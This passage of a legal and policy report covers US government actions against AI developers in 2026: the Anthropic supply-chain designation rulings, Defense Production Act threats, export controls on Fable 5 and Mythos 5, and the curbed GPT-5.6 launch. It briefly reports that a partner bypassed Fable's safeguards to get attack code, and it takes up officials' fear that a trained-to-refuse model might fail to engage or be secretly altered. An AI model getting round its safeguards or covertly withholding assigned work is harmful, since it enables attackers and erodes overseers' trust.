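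| Main safeguards | Written finding that milder measures are not reasonably available; explanation to Congress | The same written finding; notice to the supplier and a chance to reply, which an urgent security need can delay |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September |

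### Judge Lin's rulings

Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under section 3252 on 26 March. According to SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026), she wrote that nothing in the statute supported the "Orwellian notion" of branding an American company a potential adversary in this way. The injunction restored the situation as it stood on 27 February. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers.

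In her final judgment of 27 August, Lin went further and held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking. A supplier that openly insists on contract terms is doing neither. She reasoned that if officials could apply the label to any company they found too arrogant or difficult to trust, the limits Congress placed on the power would mean nothing.

Lin also found that the department had skipped the law's safeguards. Hegseth stated that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. His letters to Congress lacked the required explanation. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it used one by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. She concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. Officials had prepared the factual case after Hegseth announced the result and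 changed it during the lawsuit.

On free speech, Lin asked whether Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the penalties. Michael had assessed that the risk rose when Anthropic asserted an approval role, began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and questioned the military operation. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric. Under the law Lin applied, the government then had to prove that it would have imposed the same penalties without the criticism, and it could not. Anthropic had kept its two limits for two years while officials praised its work, and the penalties came a day after Amodei's public refusal.

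The government weakened its own case when its lawyers said that the department feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights. Lin took this as an admission that Anthropic would have faced the penalties even if it had accepted the clause on 27 February, which undercut the claim that its refusal had caused them. She added that Hegseth's earlier threat to force Anthropic to supply the department, and the government's later talks about using the Mythos model, were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

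Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before excluding it. The department had misunderstood how much control the company has over installed models, and Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake. But Lin rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed some claims against agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps.

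### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The appeals court was less sympathetic from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control of the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

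On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Anthropic had argued that "manipulate" must mean something underhand because it appears next to "sabotage" and "maliciously". The majority used the wider dictionary definition, to arrange or control. Under that definition, Anthropic manipulates how its product works by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that the company acted with "noble intentions", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

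This reading favoured the government because it connected the contract's limits to Claude's training. Katsas wrote that because Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce contractual limits through training, the department could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with installed models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority did not need that claim, since the company trains each new version.

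The majority also accepted that milder measures would not be enough. It let Hegseth choose a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority doubted that the label had harmed Anthropic's reputation more than an ordinary termination on the same grounds would have.

Section 4713 normally requires notice before a designation, but Anthropic received none. Hegseth had declared the matter urgent, and the majority held that the Constitution allowed him to act first and hear the company afterwards. It treated the department's failure to follow the statute's procedure as harmless because a hearing would not have changed his decision. That test is generous to the government, since it is easier to say a hearing would have made no difference when an official has firmly made up his mind.

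On retaliation, the majority found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential. Amodei had argued for AI regulation for years without losing any government work, and the department had kept negotiating after he published articles calling for limits.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should cover only deliberately subversive or deceptive acts of the same kind. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor that maintains a lawful restriction in good faith must give in to the secretary or risk designation as "a national security threat". At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

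Her warning matters in practice. National Law Review points out that a software company that can cut off a non-paying customer could also "deny" the government a service, and that any company that can send updates could "manipulate" its product. The 2018 act still requires the secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. But the majority deferred heavily to Hegseth on the second point, so these requirements may not restrain a determined official much.

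### Why the courts disagreed

The majority said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. That section concerns an "adversary" who "subverts" a system, which requires a hostile purpose, while the other statute covers "any person" who could "manipulate" one, with or without such a purpose. This difference in wording is enough to explain why the section 3252 designation fell and the other stood.

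Lin found unlawful retaliation and a harmful denial of notice. The D.C. Circuit considered the same events and found neither, partly because the two courts were judging different acts. Lin was reviewing a designation as well as the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which contained insults and applied across the government. The appeals court was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is easier to explain as a buyer's decision.

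The judges also read the same evidence differently. The majority cited the refused requests and the dispute over the military operation as grounds for doubting Claude. Lin thought both incidents had been resolved and showed no ill will. The officials probably had more than one motive, since Michael's list mixed complaints about terms and publicity. Lin's test was whether the government would have acted without the speech, which is difficult to prove on a mixed record. The finding of retaliation is convincing for the president's order and for Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic, neither of which was needed to protect a military system. It is less certain for the exclusion from Pentagon work, which Hegseth might well have ordered over the contract term alone.

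### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the panel turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches almost every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argues that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's decisions on notice. In August, the court held that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese company, before listing it as a Chinese military company. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

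The government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026). The petition was still undecided on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the petition because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

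### What the exclusion covers and what it costs

Under the surviving designation, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in work for the department. According to Mondaq, the department has until 30 September to end all its dealings with Anthropic. Contractors have to act only when a Pentagon contracting officer applies the order to their contract in writing, and they may keep using Claude for unrelated business. Lin's judgment still blocks the wider measures, so civilian agencies may use Claude and military suppliers may do business with Anthropic.

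The rule covers anything a contractor uses "as part of the performance of the contract", but the boundary is less clear in practice. National Law Review asks whether the rule covers an accounting or personnel tool that runs on Claude and supports the contract only indirectly. Contractors who are unsure may drop Anthropic altogether, which would bring back some of the boycott that Lin struck down.

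Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner, which had been paying it millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence.

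The revenue figures are the company's own estimates of what would have happened without an injunction, but the customers' inquiries and the lost contract were real events. The D.C. Circuit's majority noted that Anthropic's valuation had since risen above $900 billion, which is good evidence that the exclusion from Pentagon work alone did not cripple the company. But it is little guide to the damage the broader measures would have caused, because Lin had blocked them within a month.

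Trade associations told Lin that their members feared being treated like Anthropic, without any findings or process. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit and one supported the department. Anthropic's supporters included former military leaders and, in a personal capacity, employees of OpenAI and Google. Both companies compete for the same contracts and stand to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, but the majority's reading of the law applies to them too.

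Congress could narrow the definition in section 4713 or decide itself which uses of AI the military may demand. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill, but it covers a separate issue, incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Unless Congress or the full court steps in, the Pentagon may have legal grounds to exclude a developer that trains its models to refuse certain tasks, even if the developer has never refused a contract term.

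## Compelling a company to supply its technology

Before Hegseth excluded Anthropic, he threatened to force it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950 for the Korean War. Presidents have since used the Act for purposes as different as producing missiles and delivering baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

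Three of the Act's original seven parts, called titles, are still in force. Title I contains the powers to compel companies. Title III lets the president offer companies loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, and Title VII includes a power to demand information. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the Title I powers differ greatly in how far they go and how often presidents have used them.

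| Power | What the president can do | Past use | Possible use on an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority (Title I) | Move a government order ahead of a company's other orders | Routine in defence purchasing, including software | Process the Pentagon's requests first |
| Compelled acceptance (Title I) | Make a capable company accept and carry out a contract | Largely untested | Sell to the Pentagon after refusing to |
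| Allocation (Title I) | Distribute materials, services and facilities on conditions the president sets | Rationing of aluminium and copper in the Korean War; little used since | Supply a model on the government's terms |
| Information (Title VII) | Require businesses to report | President Biden's AI order of 2023 | Report safety tests and training runs |

Biden's order used only the last of these powers. It required developers to report to the government but left them free to decide what to build and whom to sell it to. Republicans had described even these rules as overreach. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which Rozenshtein calls an enormous escalation.

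Biden's order makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, but it does little to settle whether a particular order under Title I would be lawful. That depends on what the order requires, and Hegseth never issued one, so he never had to define what he was demanding.

### Faster access to the existing product

The government's case is strongest if it only wants its orders filled first. The Act lets the president give defence orders priority, and agencies use this power regularly. If Anthropic were short of computing capacity, it would have to run the Pentagon's requests before those of commercial customers.

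Anthropic's best argument could be that its usage policy is one of its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Under the regulations, a company can reject a priority order from a buyer who won't meet those terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. If the argument succeeded, the Pentagon would get priority over other customers but face the same restrictions as before. Since it already had access to Claude, this would not have settled the dispute.

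### The same model without contractual limits

Rozenshtein thinks the Pentagon most likely wanted the existing model without Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government could argue that this is the same product, with the same abilities, sold on different terms. It could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate.

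Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service it sells and that it offers nobody a version without them, so the Pentagon would be demanding a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, found that some federal agencies believe they can force companies to accept orders for things they don't normally make. Baker thinks Congress would have had to grant such a power clearly, and it hasn't. The regulations also let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

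The major questions doctrine also supports the company. It makes courts sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs. But Congress plainly meant the Defense Production Act to let presidents direct parts of the economy, so the doctrine is less useful here than against the tariffs.

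Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, said neither side should expect an easy win. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government. Anthropic's argument is also weaker because it had already sold the Pentagon a version of Claude under a looser policy than its commercial one, which suggests the terms can change without changing the product.

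### A retrained model

Even without the contractual limits, Claude would refuse some tasks because of its training, so officials might demand a new version. Their best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, which could cover retraining. They could add that Anthropic trains new versions regularly and had already made one for national security work.

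Anthropic could argue much more convincingly in this case that the government wants a new product. It could also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If a developer makes editorial choices when it trains a model, an order to remove Claude's refusals would force Anthropic to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some automated selection of content is protected speech, but several justices doubted how far that principle goes, and nobody knows whether it covers training.

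*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, describes an imagined dispute in which the developer makes a practical objection that the government can't specify the product it wants, because nobody fully understands how a model's refusals relate to its intelligence. An official can count ventilators on delivery, but would struggle to tell whether reluctant engineers had done their best work on a model. The objection is easy to overstate, since developers can often reduce refusals with modest extra training. Even so, the government would be most likely to lose on this demand.

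### Why a threat can work without a ruling

The Act carries criminal penalties, so a company that thinks an order is unlawful takes a serious risk by ignoring it. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take days to get. The Pentagon would have what it wanted until a judge acted.

Baker observes that merely having a possible power to compel a company can give the government enough leverage to get its way through consultation. Legal uncertainty adds to that leverage, because a cautious company may prefer a bad contract to a court case it could lose. Anthropic was also isolated, since other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

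In jhallard's scenario, political risk frightens investors and leaves the developer unable to pay for the computing power it has ordered, before the government has seized any chips. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is evidence against this, since its valuation kept climbing after the threat.

Anthropic did not give in to the threat, and Hegseth turned to exclusion instead. Uncertainty also gave the government a reason for caution, because a defeat in court would have weakened its threats against other companies. The threat drew political opposition as well. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warning that using the Act this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. The effect on other developers is harder to judge, since a company may give in without any public record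 of it.

### A supplier both dangerous and indispensable

Rozenshtein, like Judge Lin after him, finds it difficult to reconcile the threat to compel Anthropic with the threat to designate it a supply-chain risk. An order under the Act would imply that the military needs Claude badly enough to force Anthropic to provide it, while a designation implies that the military is safer without Claude.

The Pentagon could answer that a supplier can be both essential and untrustworthy. An army that distrusts a supplier has more to fear if it has no alternative. This is a good reason to worry about dependence, but the two remedies still conflict. If officials feared that Anthropic would tamper with Claude, they would hardly want to force its engineers to retrain the model.

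### Steel mills and iPhones

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and a national steel strike about to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president needed authority from the Constitution or Congress and had it from neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

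In 1952 the Defense Production Act contained a procedure for taking property, but Truman had not followed it, and the government's lawyers called it too slow for the crisis. That part of the Act has since lapsed. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which later courts have relied on heavily, explained that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when he acts against its will.

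A Title I order to Anthropic would have a stronger legal basis than Truman's order to seize the steel mills, because Congress passed the Defense Production Act. The government would lose that advantage if a court found that the Act didn't cover its demand, which is most likely if the demand is for forced retraining. Seizing the company without a new law would look much more like the steel case.

The FBI's dispute with Apple is closer to the demand for a retrained model. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the December 2015 San Bernardino shooting. Apple would have had to write software that let the FBI keep guessing the passcode without the phone erasing its data. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. Apple objected that the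 software would endanger its other customers and that an order to write code was compelled speech.

Two weeks later, a magistrate judge in New York refused a similar request about a phone in a drug case. The judge said, in a passage Rozenshtein quotes, that the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". The Justice Department dropped the California case in March after someone else found a way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the government can make a company write such software.

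Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger case against Anthropic than it had against Apple, because the Defense Production Act explicitly gives the president the power to compel companies. Judges might still hesitate to make a company build something that conflicts so directly with its own product.

### Whether the Act is still in force

The Act needs regular renewal, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times. Its powers to compel companies lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 and were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. A temporary spending law extended them to 11 December (ASA, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*). Trump signed the law on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

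Jeyaretnam (2026) reports in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* that Trump used the Act in October to boost oil production. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that such uses are part of a long expansion under both parties, which has turned a wartime law into a general tool for presidents to intervene in the economy.

When members of Congress returned on 30 November, they had no agreed plan for after 11 December, though another temporary extension of government funding looked inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. The House had also added a renewal of the Act to its annual defence bill, but MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the bill was stuck in the Senate in early November.

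A separate House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would change the powers and renew them until 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. No senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

The president can currently use Title I when he thinks it "necessary or appropriate" for national defence. The bill would delete "or appropriate" and require that the powers address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service says this could restrict when presidents use Title I. The limit may be weaker than it sounds, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves. The new requirement would also be placed in a subsection on controlling the general distribution of goods in the civilian market, so a court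 might not apply it to an order aimed at a single supplier.

Other changes would strengthen the government's position. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would raise the maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still trivial for a frontier developer. More importantly, it would let agencies waive regulations to speed up purchases of critical technologies. If AI models count as critical technologies, an agency might waive the rule that lets companies reject orders for products they don't sell.

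In March, the same committee voted 25 to 16 against directly protecting companies like Anthropic. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, had proposed forbidding agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology in ways that could harm Americans. The committee's Republican chairman, French Hill, replied that the Act is for managing scarcity and that buying for national defence will always involve uses someone objects to, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). Hill's point about scarcity also counts against Hegseth's threat, because Claude was not scarce and the Pentagon's complaint was about the terms.

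### Taking over a company

Under full nationalization, the state would own a developer and direct its work. Partial nationalization could mean a large shareholding, seats on the board or a government veto over releases while private investors kept most of the company. According to the Cairo Review, a softer version is already under way, and gradually tightening control is likely to leave developers looking like defence contractors, still in private hands.

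The article names four events that could push Washington further: a model with clearly dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials discover too late, military dependence on frontier models, or a Chinese breakthrough. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI, but the article treats this as early contingency planning. The DPA Modernization Act would make even partial ownership difficult. The bill would keep any government stake acquired under the Act below 15 percent and allow investment only in companies that couldn't raise private money on reasonable terms, which the leading developers have been able to do.

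A government that took over a developer might also fail to get what it wanted. According to jhallard, there is no settled recipe for a frontier model, and a few researchers with particular knowledge can determine whether a company leads or falls behind. Many of them are already rich, care about the company's mission and can move freely to a rival, since California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. Those who stayed might work less hard. In jhallard's scenario, the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

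The scenario is invented, and it assumes that the government wants a steady supply of new models. A government that only wanted to stop others from using a dangerous model could do so even if every researcher left. The government may also depend less on staff knowledge as AI systems do more of the research, because seizing the models and computers would give it some of that research ability.

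## Orders and requests that delay or limit a model's release

A government that only wants to keep a dangerous model away from other people can block its release without taking over the developer. At the start of 2026, the Trump administration seemed unlikely to do this. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists orders from January and December 2025 that promoted AI and cut regulation. But by late June 2026, a government order had led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and officials were approving the first customers for a new OpenAI model one at a time.

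### From Mythos to the executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered it for defensive work through Project Glasswing, a programme whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The model's abilities alarmed officials because other companies would build similar models, and some might take less care over who used them.

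The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* attributes a significant shift in federal AI policy to Mythos, and the timing is consistent with that. Anthropic says it spent the ten weeks to 30 June working with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies on the approach behind Trump's executive order. That work would have started in late April.

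In May, the White House invited leading AI executives to an executive order signing and then abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that officials had been fighting for weeks over how restrictive and how mandatory the testing programme should be. Lennett describes the shelved draft as nearly identical to the order Trump signed on 2 June, so the last round of argument apparently changed little.

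The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as covered frontier models. Agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days.

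Those 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", whom it selects with the government. The order sets no limit on how long the trusted-partner stage can last, so a developer that follows every step could wait much longer than 30 days before releasing the model to the public.

Trump wrote that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. He also left intact the powers that agencies have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, and gave nobody a right to enforce the order in court. Officials have since cited the order as proof that no model needs federal permission, but its wording is narrower than that.

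### How an export order stopped sales at home

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026).

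Under the "deemed export" rule in American export law, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed to know the nationality of its users inside the United States as well as abroad. Checking nationality at login would not have been enough, because other businesses build Claude into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that foreign employees, and automated agents working for them, can reach a model indirectly through such tools. Americans lost access too, though Lutnick had not forbidden sales to them, because Anthropic could not separate them from other users.

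The restriction also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that this might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted them two weeks later.

His letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig calls the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

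Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a weakness in the order's legal basis. Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but he restricted foreign nationals of every country. He also cited a better-fitting statute, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

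The second, more basic weakness is that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and a person who types a question into Fable receives only an answer. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. BIS stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

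Commerce could reply that a model's answers leak the technology behind it. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies, and Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese companies doing this. But engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, and the deemed-export rule still exempts finished programs. Rozenshtein suggests Commerce could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology if they contain information needed to build cyber weapons. That might justify blocking those answers, but it is a weaker argument for banning the whole model, which also helps with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets.

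Rozenshtein considers the order's legal framework at least plausible on its face, and more plausible than the one behind the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation. The Harvard essay is more sceptical. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which supports the sceptical view because the bill would be unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such access. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted it a week later, so the court may never rule on its legality.

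### What the November chip rule changed

In its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of some advanced models to the list of controlled technologies. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally remove the entry for model weights until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

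The removal had limited practical effect because nobody had been enforcing the entry, and Lutnick had not relied on it in June. Developers no longer face a general licence requirement specific to model weights, but BIS can still send a letter to one company about one model.

The rest of the November rule concerns remote access to chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS had advised that providing computing power was a service its rules did not cover. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority. It also identifies signs of a split within the government, because BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at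 the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

The rule gives Commerce some help if it ever has to defend another order like the one on Fable, because officials now say openly that remote use can fall under export law. The help is limited because the November licence requirement applies to chips that someone ships, and a customer in Paris can ask Fable a question without any goods being shipped.

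### Why officials acted, and how Anthropic replied

The government's public case came mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. In the account Rozenshtein relays, a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, showed that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon operable. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

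A second complaint was about Anthropic's attitude. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's view that the company's reaction to the warning led to the order. A third concern was that the models would reach the wrong people. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026).

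Anthropic disputed the facts in its statement of 12 June, saying that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and repair the flaws. When it later tested other models on the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report.

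The company ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in that result. But outsiders could easily repeat them, since most of the models were sold to the public. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, examined Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the flaw Amazon found was a weak reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users.

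Uncertainty gave officials a better argument for acting. A credible source had warned them about a model that had been on sale for three days. Acting on a mistaken warning would deprive customers of a product for a few weeks, while waiting when the warning was right could let attackers do irreversible damage. The company's response was relevant to that choice because a developer that is slow to accept a warning will leave a real vulnerability open for longer.

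This argument justifies an urgent measure against Fable, but it is a much weaker reason to include Mythos 5. Anthropic's trusted partners already had Mythos, the less guarded version, so a way around Fable's safeguards revealed nothing new about what those partners could do. Officials seem to have recognised the difference, because they restored Mythos first. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply it to a list of approved organisations while the ban on Fable stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time.

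The shutdown also hurt defenders. Axios reported that it had stunted allies' cyber capabilities around the world, and a commentary in Transformer, *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, argued that it had not improved safety at all. The government could answer that it reopened access for vetted defenders after two weeks. Some of the harm outlasted the order, though. The new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often when programmers are checking their own code.

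Anthropic had little chance to appeal. Kessler said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, do not have to approve an "is informed" letter, and no interagency review took place. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but that is harder than showing that a decision was unreasonable. The government argues that emergencies need speed and that Anthropic got the order lifted in 18 days by negotiating. But Anthropic was negotiating with the department that had imposed the order, and no independent official could have overruled Lutnick if the talks had failed.

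Some observers suspected that the government issued the order because of a grudge against Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Within two weeks, officials had intervened with OpenAI as well.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the launch. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A person familiar with the request said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also discussed the launch with Lutnick, who wanted to be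 sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. The government had approved each of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But Altman told his staff that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). He also said OpenAI had made clear to the government that this was not its preferred long-term arrangement.

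The Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests in the following days, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a person familiar with the talks said the administration had given the company a green light, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the companies.

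The official was right about the law, since no statute or order required OpenAI to wait. But the statement is hard to believe as an account of what happened. OpenAI delayed a launch it wanted to make, sold to customers the government had accepted, and opened sales after officials had finished testing.

The two episodes also make it less likely that the order against Anthropic was purely a punishment. Officials asked both companies to hold back a powerful model. OpenAI agreed and waited 13 days, while Anthropic refused and received a binding order. That fits Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, except that officials again skipped the middle steps. They also asked OpenAI before its launch but Anthropic after Fable was on sale, when withdrawing it would cost far more. However, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios the government had tried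 to get Anthropic to pause the release.

### When informal pressure becomes unlawful

Officials may ask a company for almost anything and criticise it if it refuses, but the First Amendment limits what they can do to suppress speech, including by threatening a company that carries someone else's speech. The Supreme Court drew that distinction in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had been sending book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers later visited to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Court ruled that the commission was running an unconstitutional system of censorship, and objected that distributors had no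 hearing and no prompt review by a judge.

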